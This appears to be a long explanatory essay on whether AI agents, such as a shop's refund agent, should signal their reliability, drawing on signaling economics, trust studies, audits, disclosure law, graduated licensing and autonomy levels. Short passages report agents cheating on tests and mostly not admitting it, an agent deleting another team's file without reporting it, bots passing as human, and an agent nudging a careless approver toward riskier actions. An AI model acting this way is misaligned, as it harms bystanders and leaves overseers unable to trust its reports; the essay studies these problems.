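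Only the estimate made people's predictions significantly more accurate, though they liked both kinds of information. Afterwards, 84% agreed that the record was useful and 79% agreed that the estimate was. In written comments, 31 people preferred real data and 30 preferred estimates.

The researchers took the measured success rate for the exact task and presented it as the robot's estimate. The experiment therefore shows that a measured rate for the right task is more useful than one for a similar task. It isn't good evidence for relying on an agent's own statements, because a real robot's estimate could be much worse than either rate.

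Even with these unusually good estimates, people predicted the outcome correctly only 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

Until someone runs the test that Rabanser and colleagues propose, the shop's safer choice is to show the measured rate for the customer's kind of claim. It could add the agent's own confidence once past decisions show that, within a kind of claim, the agent is right more often when it is more confident. Even then, the letter should give the measured success rate at that level of confidence, not the agent's own figure.

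## What would make the signal honest?

A measured success rate protects the customer only if the shop prints the rate it measured. If the agent gets 75% of claims about faulty goods right but the shop prints 95% in its letter, the customer can't check the figure. She will probably give up an appeal worth making, and the shop will keep her $160.

Developers, who sell agents to shops, have a similar motive to exaggerate because buyers like confidence. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges helped people answer correctly but made them less willing to use the system. A developer whose agent admits doubt may therefore lose sales to a rival whose agent never does.

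Some companies exaggerate how well their AI works. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general-purpose content. The settlement required Workado to keep evidence for any such claim and write to its customers, but it included no fine.

### When talk is cheap

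Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it takes no money or effort and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the amount a sensible listener can learn from such messages depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are.

Suppose a developer selling an agent to a shop knows the agent's accuracy, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 80% to 100%. The shop wants to know the true figure. The developer wants the shop to believe a figure 2 points higher, which would help the sale without tempting the shop to give the agent work it will botch. If the shop believed exact figures, the developer would add 2 points to each, so the shop can't believe them.

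In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the shop's belief and the belief that side wants. At most two messages remain credible here: "good", meaning 80% to 86% accurate, and "excellent", meaning 86% to 100%. The shop assumes the midpoint, which is 83% for "good" and 93% for "excellent". A developer whose agent is 86% accurate wants the shop to believe 88%. Both midpoints are 5 points from 88%, so either message serves the developer equally well. A developer with a worse agent prefers to say "good" and one with a better agent prefers to say "excellent", so neither has a reason to lie.

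If the developer wants the shop to believe a figure 5 or more points too high, the shop can't learn anything even from the two vague messages. A developer that wants every shop to think as highly of its agent as possible is in this position, so the shop should ignore the developer's accuracy claims unless something else backs them up.

### Signals that are expensive to fake

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a costly message can be credible when a free one would not be. In Spence's example, an employer can't tell which applicants will produce work worth 2 and which will produce work worth 1. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education.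 More productive applicants spend only 0.75 to gain 1, so they do. Employers can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even though in this example it teaches the applicants nothing.

The signal works because it costs bad senders more than good ones. A money-back guarantee could do the same for AI agents. If a developer promises $50 for every wrong refusal, the promise costs an average of $1 per decision when the agent wrongly refuses 2% of the time, and $5 when it wrongly refuses 10% of the time. If shops will pay $2 more per decision for an agent with the guarantee, only the developer of the more accurate agent can afford to offer it.

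However, this assumes that customers discover wrong refusals. If they discover only one in five, the guarantee costs the good developer 20 cents and the bad one $1. Both can then offer it, so it doesn't help the shop tell the developers apart.

*Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments* (Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan, 2026) cites a concern that AI makes many signals easier to produce and so less informative. A long, careful letter was once modest evidence that a clerk had spent time on a claim, but the refund agent can write one about a claim it has misread. The turquoise lamps in China had a similar weakness, since a car that couldn't drive itself could have them just as easily.

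Rani and colleagues study signals that an agent sends through its actions. In their example, a robot is cleaning a house that has a safe full of valuables. The robot can shut the door to the room with the safe before it starts, or take a route that visibly leads away from that room. In their user study, people preferred the robot that kept its distance. Such behaviour gives up something a thief would want, so it is evidence about the robot's intentions, but a robot with no interest in the safe may still be bad at cleaning.

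### When silence is bad news

A developer that can't lie can still withhold information. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, silence doesn't help a seller with something to hide.

Suppose four developers have agents that are 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% accurate. Each can choose whether to publish its figure, and buyers can check any published figure. If nobody publishes, buyers assume each agent has the average accuracy, about 81%, so the developers at 95% and 90% benefit from publishing. Once they do, buyers assume the other two agents average 70%, so the developer at 80% publishes too. Only the developer at 60% stays silent, and buyers can infer its agent's accuracy from that silence.

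Nothing like this had happened with AI agents by the end of 2025, when *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no information about outside testing for most agents. The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has a figure and can check it once it is published, which they usually can't. Many sellers have probably never measured how often their agents are right, so buyers can't tell whether a seller that publishes nothing has a bad record or no record.

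There is also no agreed measure, so a shop can publish whichever one makes its agent look best. The argument also depends on people noticing when a figure is missing. The customer with the boots has never seen an accuracy figure on any shop's letter, so she has no reason to read anything into its absence.

These conditions could change if a few large shops printed audited rates for each kind of claim in the same format. Customers might then wonder why other shops didn't.

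### Making exaggeration unprofitable

For a seller who cares only about money, exaggerating pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $300,000 by claiming 99% accuracy for an agent that is right 90% of the time. If the penalty is $2 million but the chance of detection is only 5%, the expected penalty is $100,000, so the developer can still expect to profit from lying. To deter the lie, a regulator would have to raise the penalty above $6 million or the chance of detection above 15%.

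Raising the chance of detection may be the easier of the two, because a 9-point exaggeration is not hard to find. An auditor could recheck 50 of the agent's decisions, chosen at random, and reject the claim of 99% accuracy if three or more were wrong. An agent with 90% accuracy would fail this test about 89% of the time, while one with 99% accuracy would fail less than 2% of the time. At $5 a check, the audit costs $250. If the auditor visits one developer in five, the chance of detection is about 18% and the expected penalty is about $355,000, so lying is no longer profitable.

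The difficulty is getting access to the decisions, which only the shop and perhaps the developer hold. An auditor who let either of them choose the 50 would learn little.

A *proper scoring rule* works on the confidence attached to each decision. Rabanser and colleagues define it as a rule that gives the sender an incentive to report its true belief, because any other figure worsens the expected score. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, is one such rule. If the true chance of success is q and the agent states c, its expected score is

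q × (1 − q) + (c − q)²

The agent's statement doesn't affect the first part. The second part is zero when the agent states its true chance of being right, and grows the more it exaggerates or understates that chance. For a decision with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 90% gives 0.33. If the shop deducted $10 times the score from the developer's fee, the exaggeration would cost the developer an average of 90 cents per decision.

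Some plausible scoring rules don't reward honesty. If the shop penalized the plain gap instead of the squared gap, an honest 60% would have an expected penalty of 0.48, while claiming 100% would have an expected penalty of 0.40. The developer would do best to have the agent claim certainty about every decision that was more likely right than wrong.

Even a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only about recorded outcomes. If 40% of a group of refusals are wrong but only a quarter of the wrong ones are discovered, the records will show 90% success, and the agent will get its best score by stating 90%. The penalty for exaggerating must also be larger than what the developer gains from it. If the shop prefers a confident letter because it discourages customers from appealing, the shop won't impose such a rule on its developer without outside pressure.

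### What honesty costs the sender

People can think less of a sender for admitting any use of AI, whatever its quality. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in 13 experiments that people trusted others less when those others disclosed using AI. The experiments covered people from supervisors to professors and tasks from correspondence to art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, more than 5,000 people took part, and softer wording didn't prevent the loss of trust. People lost even more trust when someone else exposed the AI use.

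In Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a dismissal notice from the managing director to a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw a loading wheel instead. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. A replication gave the same pattern.

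Firing someone is a delicate task, so the penalty for disclosing AI use could well be smaller for a routine letter about boots. Schilke and Reimann's explanation supports this. In their data, disclosure made the director's methods seem unusual, which made the director seem less committed and less sincere. They expect the penalty to shrink as using AI becomes routine.

Disclosure can also make people think the sender is less able. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which readers trusted a text equally whether or not its label mentioned AI, but thought the writer less qualified when it did. Disclosure can change behaviour too. MediaCat UK's *AI disclosure* reports on an analysis of eight advertising studies, in which disclosure cut click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker for advertisements that stressed the efficiency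 of machines. A refund desk is probably more like the advertisements that stressed efficiency.

Explaining more about how AI was used doesn't seem to restore the trust lost by disclosing it. Trusting News' *New research* tested news stories and found that readers lost more trust when they learned AI was involved than they regained from details of how journalists had used and checked it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a small experiment with 40 people, found that trust was about the same with a one-line disclosure as with none, while a detailed disclosure lowered trust in lifestyle articles.

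The findings are mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) lists similar penalties in news but both positive and negative effects in advertising, and notes that the studies it covers all used American, Dutch or British samples. For research papers, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites evidence that readers speculate about a text's origin when AI use isn't disclosed, and trust the text more when it is. Disclosure may therefore help a sender whom people already suspect of using AI, and more people will have that suspicion as AI becomes common.

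These studies are about people who use AI. The best-known evidence on agents that deal with people directly comes from Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do well if both cooperate, but each does better individually by defecting. About half played against another person and half against a bot. The researchers told some players the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

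Bots that passed as human won more cooperation than real humans did, mainly because they kept cooperation from declining over the game. When players knew they faced a bot, cooperation was about ten percentage points lower, which eliminated the bot's advantage. Telling 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as human made essentially no difference.

This result is worrying for track-record signals. The players had up to 50 rounds of direct experience with the bot, which is better evidence than any label, and they still cooperated less with it. But a player could have judged the bot correctly and exploited it anyway, because defecting against a bot hurts nobody's feelings.

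Later experiments have had mixed results. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three sessions against the same language model. The researchers introduced it as a human, a rule-based program and a language model in turn, and the label significantly affected most measures of cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) cite several other studies in which people cooperated less with a partner they knew to be an AI, but they did not find this in their own experiment.

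In the experiment, 234 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 or, in one group, another person. They all knew whether they were playing an AI or a person. Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a person, though the gap had largely closed by the last games.

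The study isn't a direct replication, since the partner was a modern chatbot. Nobody played a human without chatting, so the penalty may still have existed in the silent games. But the study suggests that an agent that can explain what it will do, and then does it, needn't be penalized for admitting it is an AI. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 90% of its games and rarely defected first.

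Where the trust penalty exists, it weakens the pressure to publish a good record. Suppose that publishing reminds buyers that AI is involved, and that this reduces their trust in each of the four developers as much as a 15-point drop in accuracy would. The developer at 95% would then seem no better than one at 80%, slightly below the 81% that buyers assume about a silent one, so nobody would publish. If the law makes everyone disclose the AI, the penalty applies whether or not they publish, and the best developers once again have a reason to do so. Mandatory status signals might therefore encourage voluntary track records, although nobody seems to have tested this.

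### Who could keep the record?

In the interviews for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), participants often saw disclosing AI use as an "honour" system because nobody verified it. Track records have the same problem unless someone other than the sender keeps or checks them.

Outside testers could help make the signal honest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks. Its researchers write the tests, run them on new models and publish every result. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished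 without reporting it. The members of that team were bystanders, and a cheating rate would have been useful to whoever gave the agent access to their files.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. Developers could still train on similar questions, which would improve the score more than the behaviour. The company has a policy on independence, but its tracker includes results for a version of an Nvidia model that carries Gray Swan's name, so readers have to trust it to mark its own work as strictly as everyone else's.

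Models can also game a test without help from their developers. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that attempted cybersecurity exercises. On average, they passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included finding published solutions online. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Asking the models afterwards doesn't reliably reveal cheating. All five models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A track record based on test scores is therefore trustworthy only if someone has examined how the agent got them.

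Academic researchers are another source. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton publish their results on a public dashboard, and they warn that developers could game the measures. For each task, they calculate consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The result is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so a developer could get a perfect consistency score with a refund agent that refused every claim.

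Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure reliability separately from accuracy, but a developer could advertise one and omit the other. The developer could also quote only the overall reliability score, which excludes safety. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare catastrophes, so a reader who sees only the overall score won't know whether the agent causes them.

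The dashboard also tests each model with a single set of supporting software per benchmark. The shop's agent has its own instructions and tools, so it may do better or worse than the same model did at Princeton.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* helps readers find what developers have published about their agents. Because it relies largely on what they choose to publish, a developer could improve its entry by releasing a flattering report that nobody has checked.

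The customer can't learn from any of these sources whether the agent that wrote her letter is the one in the record. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) proposes that autonomous agents be required to produce a cryptographic token on demand. The token would prove that the agent is artificial and identify the product. If the agent learns from its surroundings, the token would also carry a fingerprint of its ownership and training history. Her email program could then look up the product's record.

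The group asked how to stop people from forging tokens, perhaps to pass as bots and avoid blame. Even a genuine token could mislead. A developer could keep a good identifier while replacing the model with a cheaper one, which a registry could address by requiring a new identifier for each new model. A developer could also drop an identifier with a bad record and start afresh, so the registry could tell people to treat an unknown agent as they would a poor one. Running such a registry would be harder than licensing drivers, because software can have any number of names.

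A developer could also pad the record with easy work. Suppose the refund agent gets 98% of simple returns right and 75% of claims about faulty goods. If 40% of its claims are about faulty goods, its overall record is 89%. If the developer adds enough simple returns to bring that share down to 5%, the record rises to 97%, though the agent is no better at either kind of claim. Reporting a separate rate for each kind would prevent this, provided the developer doesn't decide which claims count as simple.

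### What the law requires now

AI disclosure laws mostly require telling bystanders that an AI is acting, and telling the businesses and professionals who use it how well it performs.

| Rule | Discloses that an AI is acting | Discloses how well it performs | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | No | People who deal with the system directly |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | Businesses and public bodies that use the system |
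| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, marketing rules | No, but they ban misleading claims of self-driving | No | Buyers and users of vehicles |
| US federal rule on health-record software | Yes, for predictive tools | Yes | Clinicians and hospitals |
| California's law on AI messages to patients | Yes | No | Patients |

The European status signal described at the start comes from Article 50, which is already in force and covers the refund agent. Articles 13 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Article 15 requires providers to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Article 13 requires those instructions to describe circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

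These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The act also provides for a public database of high-risk systems, and most entries must include the instructions for use. A rejected job applicant could in principle look up how accurate the recruiter's system was in tests, but the customer with the boots couldn't do the same for the refund agent, because refund agents aren't on the high-risk list.

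Britain's Automated Vehicles Act targets exaggeration. It lets ministers reserve terms for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and it makes it an offence to market other vehicles in a way likely to confuse people about whether those vehicles can safely drive themselves. In 2025 the government consulted on reserving terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless", and planned to have the whole act in effect in the second half of 2027.

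The safety principles behind authorisation must be written with the aim of having automated vehicles drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, although the act doesn't require anyone to publish a crash rate. If authorisation works as intended, a buyer who sees the word "self-driving" on an advertisement will learn something about the vehicle's competence as well as its status, because the government will have checked the vehicle before allowing the word to be used.

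A 2024 US federal rule required developers of certified health-record software to give its users details of any predictive tools they supplied with it, starting in January 2025. The details include the tool's intended use, how the developer tested it, and measures of its validity and fairness. A doctor could use them to decide how much weight to give a warning that a patient is likely to develop sepsis. The rule gave patients nothing comparable. In December 2025 the health department proposed abolishing these requirements as part of a programme of deregulation.

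Patients in California do get a status signal. Since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to say so and explain how to reach a human. The duty doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The notice marks messages that no professional has checked, much like the notice suggested earlier for unreviewed refund decisions.

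No rule in the table would require the shop to tell her how often its agent is right. If the shop chose to tell her and lied, ordinary consumer law would probably apply. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices bans false statements that are likely to affect whether a consumer exercises a contractual right, which could well include a false claim of 95% accuracy attached to a refusal. But a shop that prints an honest figure of 75% may still have to defend it if somebody challenges it, a risk the shop could avoid by printing nothing.

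## When is it better to restrict an agent than to warn people about it?

A restriction is any limit on what an agent may do without a human, such as a list of permitted tasks, a maximum refund or a rule that somebody must approve each decision. The shop could have its staff decide claims about faulty goods, instead of printing on its letters that its agent gets 75% of them right. Having staff decide would protect the customer with the boots even if she didn't read her letter closely, but it would cost the shop more than a warning, which leaves the checking to her.

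### Who has to be careful?

The shop uses an agent to save staff time. If the shop only warns customers about the agent's mistakes, it shifts some of that work to the customer, who spends an evening looking for a receipt. She gets nothing in return, except perhaps slightly lower prices.

Jack Stilgoe, who led the British survey on self-driving cars, describes a precedent from the 1920s in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. As cars spread through American cities, the motor industry persuaded the cities to reorganise their streets around cars. Children learned the new safety rules at school, and people who broke them were called "jaywalkers". Pedestrians had to do much of the adapting, even though the danger came from the cars.

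Stilgoe fears something similar with self-driving cars. He borrows the sociologist Brian Wynne's idea that a new technology is a real-time experiment whose effects nobody can fully know in advance. On public roads, people who never agreed to take part in the experiment share its risks, while the companies keep most of what they learn to themselves.

The main example in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* is a crash in Florida in May 2016. Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the road. Tesla described the software as "in a public beta phase", and the car had also warned Brown. He used Autopilot for 37 and a half minutes, had his hands off the wheel for 37 of them, and touched it eight times in response to the warnings. The Florida Highway Patrol blamed the truck driver, and a federal investigation then found Brown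 at fault as well. A restriction, such as software that slowed the car to a stop when he kept letting go, would have been harder to ignore.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation. In March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were disabled while Uber's software was driving. Yet soon afterwards, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the car's safety driver might face charges.

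Bystanders can also end up with the blame. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published reports of its self-driving cars' accidents and attributed all but one to human drivers. A surprising number were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. If so, both contributed to the crashes, but only the humans took the blame.

Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which show that blame can fall on human operators but not how often it does. In one case, the blame went to the machine and its manufacturer instead. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents during the 1980s. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. By contrast, the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 knew that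 something was wrong but lacked the information to fix it, and newspapers blamed them for the partial meltdown.

A warning could put the customer in the same position as those operators. Nobody can reasonably blame her for believing a letter with no information about the agent's reliability. But if the letter includes a warning that the agent is wrong a quarter of the time and she doesn't appeal, the shop can reply that she knew the risk.

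### What restrictions cost

People have a claim to know what they are dealing with, even when they can do little about it. Someone who doesn't know about an experiment can't object to it, complain to a politician or report what they saw. The only witness to Brown's crash who spoke to federal investigators hadn't known that Teslas had Autopilot. Restricting an agent doesn't remove people's claim to know, so a shop whose staff approve every refusal should still tell customers that software drafts the letters.

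Restrictions can also hurt the people whom the agent would have served. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a surgeon who compares self-driving cars to a medical treatment that works so well in a trial that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. More than 39,000 Americans died in motor vehicle crashes in a single year. Suppose self-driving cars could take over the driving that accounts for 1% of those deaths and halve the risk. A rule that kept them off the road for a year would then lead to about 195 more deaths, though nobody could identify which victims the cars would have saved.

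Stilgoe accepts that self-driving cars could save thousands of lives and make travel easier for disabled people. But he objects to treating a better average outcome as decisive, because the risks and benefits may go to different people. The surgeon's argument also depends on the cars being safer, which their makers can't fully establish without driving them among other people. This uncertainty is a reason to limit the cars at first, but not to ban them.

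Companies could also give the public something in return for the risk. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mutual Benefit* that companies testing self-driving cars on public roads should share some of their data through a trusted body, as compensation and as a means of control. This would help the community as a whole more than a person hit by one of the cars.

### What limits did for novice drivers

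Graduated licensing is the best-studied set of restrictions on beginners. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016) conclude in *Learning to Drive Safely* that it is the only policy shown to make young novice drivers safer. Driving lessons help people pass the test, but nobody has shown that they reduce crashes.

Queensland, in Australia, tightened its licensing scheme for new drivers in July 2007. Learners under 25 needed 100 hours of supervised practice and had to wait a year, instead of six months, before driving alone. In their first year of driving alone, they could carry only one passenger under 21 between 11 pm and 5 am, not counting family, and could not use a phone. The state also barred them from high-powered cars for three years.

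Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018), in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, linked the state's licence records to police reports of crashes that injured somebody. They tested whether the monthly crash rate jumped when the new rules began, and whether its trend changed afterwards. For comparison, they did the same for drivers aged 25 to 29 with full licences, whom the reform didn't affect.

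| Yearly fall in crashes per licence holder after the reform | All injury crashes | Fatal and serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All novices, including learners | 13.1% | 5.4% |
| Provisional drivers, who drive alone under limits | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| Drivers aged 25 to 29 with full licences | 6.7% | 2.4% |

The top row probably overstates the reform's effect. The reform kept people as learners for longer, and learners rarely crash, so some of the fall may only reflect a larger share of learners among the novices. The other two rows make a fairer comparison. If the older drivers show what would have happened without the reform, provisional drivers crashed about 13% less after five years than they otherwise would have. But chance alone could explain the gap between the two groups, by a rough calculation from the published margins of error.

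Another of the study's comparisons is stronger. Novices' share of all injury crashes in Queensland fell by about 1% a year before the reform and by 3% a year afterwards, a statistically significant change. But their share of fatal and serious crashes showed no such change, although the reform's stated aim was to reduce deaths and serious injuries. An earlier 2009 evaluation estimated that the reform had reduced fatal and serious crashes by 13%, but it was based on much less data.

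It is also unclear which part of such schemes works. Simons-Morton and Ehsani note that the benefit could come from starting to drive later, practising more or avoiding dangerous trips. In Queensland, night crashes fell by 15.9% a year and crashes with passengers by 13.5%, not much faster than novice crashes in general. Night crashes with passengers would have been the best test of the passenger limit, but there were too few to analyse separately. Queensland's novices also display plates, so the study can't show how well the limits would work without a signal. Signals and limits may support each other. New Jersey's legislators, for example, introduced decals to help police enforce the state's limits.

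A novice driver's crash risk falls fastest in the first six months and 1,000 miles of driving alone, so a limit on night driving keeps her out of the worst situations while she improves. An AI agent that handles refunds doesn't improve merely by deciding claims, so a limit on it would instead give people time to measure how good it already is.

Measuring competence under supervision might work better for an agent than for a learner driver. A parent chooses easy roads and points out hazards, which can hide the learner's weaknesses until she drives alone. But a clerk can wait until the agent has decided an ordinary claim before correcting it, so the record shows what the agent would have done by itself.

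### Giving an agent permission in stages

A regulator could apply graduated licensing to a medical AI. For example, it could let the system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions for the next 400 afterwards, and then check a weekly sample.

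As long as the physician approves each prescription in advance, she can stop a mistake before it reaches a patient. Reviewing prescriptions afterward can't do that, but it adds to the evidence about how often mistakes occur. If she finds none in 500 cases, the true error rate is probably below 0.6%.

The weekly sample is mainly useful for noticing when the system gets worse, for example after an update. Suppose the physician checks 20 decisions a week and an update raises the error rate to 5%. She would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one mistake in the first week, and an 87% chance within two weeks.

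Five hundred cases are too few to reliably reveal rare but serious harm. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 was affected. The short list of treatments protects against such harm better than the reviews do, because it limits how much harm any prescription can cause.

A patient count measures experience, as does the date on which a novice's plate comes off. It would be safer to loosen oversight only if the physician had overruled few of the prescriptions. Rabanser and colleagues recommend something similar for AI agents. An organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a closed pilot to real work, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. The requirements would depend on the job, so an agent that writes code, for example, might face stricter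 rules about deleting things.

They also argue that the requirements should be stricter for autonomous agents, whose work nobody reviews. Coding assistants could spread widely while still unreliable, because a programmer reviewed each suggestion and a bad one was only annoying.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that, unless accuracy is nearly perfect, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, which affects what restrictions can achieve. If the refund agent's mistakes are all on claims with blurred receipts, the shop can bar it from those claims and let it handle the rest. If it fails on different claims each time, no list of forbidden tasks will help, and the shop must have staff approve everything or accept the errors. Rabanser and colleagues make this argument in reply to the objection that separate requirements are unnecessary because agents will become reliable anyway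 as they become more capable. They also warn that organisations could use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

A scheme with stages needs a way to describe how much freedom an agent has. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that rules which treat all agents alike risk burdening simple ones needlessly while leaving dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, based on what the agent's user does:

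| Level | Role of the user | What it would mean at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk decides the claim and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but regularly asks the clerk for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important action |
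| 5 | Observer | The clerk can watch the agent and switch it off, but not direct it |

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, so more capable agents don't have to be more autonomous. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task.

Feng and colleagues then propose *autonomy certificates*, which would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a particular setting. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and a written case that it stays within that level. The outside body would run private tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and agents could look up. If the agent gained a new tool or moved to a new setting, the developer would have to renew the certificate, although renewal could be faster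 for minor changes.

They suggest finding the right level by testing the agent alone, then adding human help until it reaches a required success rate. Suppose the shop requires 95%. If the refund agent gets 90% of claims right alone and 96% when a clerk can approve or reject its refusals, it belongs at level 4.

The certificate would be valuable to a business deciding whether to let another company's agent into its systems. The customer with the boots would learn much less from it, because the levels describe the agent's relationship with its user and she is a bystander. She would learn from a level 4 certificate that the agent must ask someone at the shop to approve important actions, but not how carefully that person checks them. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something risky after one quick approval may be about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

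### When an unsure agent stops and asks

An agent can also restrict itself by *deferring*, which means handing a decision to a human when it is unsure. Deferral is both a restriction and a confidence signal, since the agent shows its doubt by not acting. If the refund agent defers, it might tell the customer that a staff member will look at her claim by Thursday. She waits a little longer, but she doesn't have to interpret a percentage or decide whether to appeal.

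This works only if the agent is more likely to stop when it would have been wrong. Suppose it would get 900 of 1,000 claims right by itself.

| What the agent defers | Claims for staff | Accuracy on the claims it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 90% |
| 10% of the claims it would get right and 10% of those it would get wrong | 100 | 90% |
| 10% of those it would get right and 30% of those it would get wrong | 120 | 92% |
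| 10% of those it would get right and 92% of those it would get wrong | 182 | 99% |

If an agent can't tell which of its decisions are likely to be wrong, deferring more often won't make it more accurate on the rest. To reach 99% accuracy, the agent in this example would have to recognise 92 of its 100 mistakes. Few agents in the studies described earlier came close to that, and some were about as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. For now, having agents defer when they are unsure is useful alongside other restrictions, but would be a poor replacement for them.

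The shop can decide in advance when the agent must stop, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent to judge its own competence. For example, the agent might need approval to refuse any claim about faulty goods or to pay out more than $500. Feng and colleagues describe agents whose users specify beforehand which actions need approval. Such rules work even if the agent is wrongly confident, but the shop has to foresee which actions matter, and an agent might not recognise that an action falls under a rule.

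Deferral also requires a human who can take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated planes, where they monitored the systems more than they steered. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it, and four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Elish notes that, under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard, the crew was the only part of the system that could have failed.

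A refund can wait until Thursday, so the clerk has time to read the file, but she may stop reading carefully if she approves nearly everything. Feng and colleagues call this "meaningless rubber stamping", and they worry that an agent with aims of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. If the shop gives the clerk only 30 seconds for each claim, she could also become a moral crumple zone, with her name on wrong refusals that she had no fair chance to prevent. The shop could test whether she is checking by occasionally giving her a decision that it knows is wrong.

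### Choosing between the two

The choice depends partly on what people can do with a warning. Suppose the shop saves $10 on every claim its agent decides, staff would decide those claims correctly, and a wrong refusal costs the customer $160. The agent wrongly refuses 25% of claims about faulty goods, so without a warning it costs customers an average of $40 for each of these claims.

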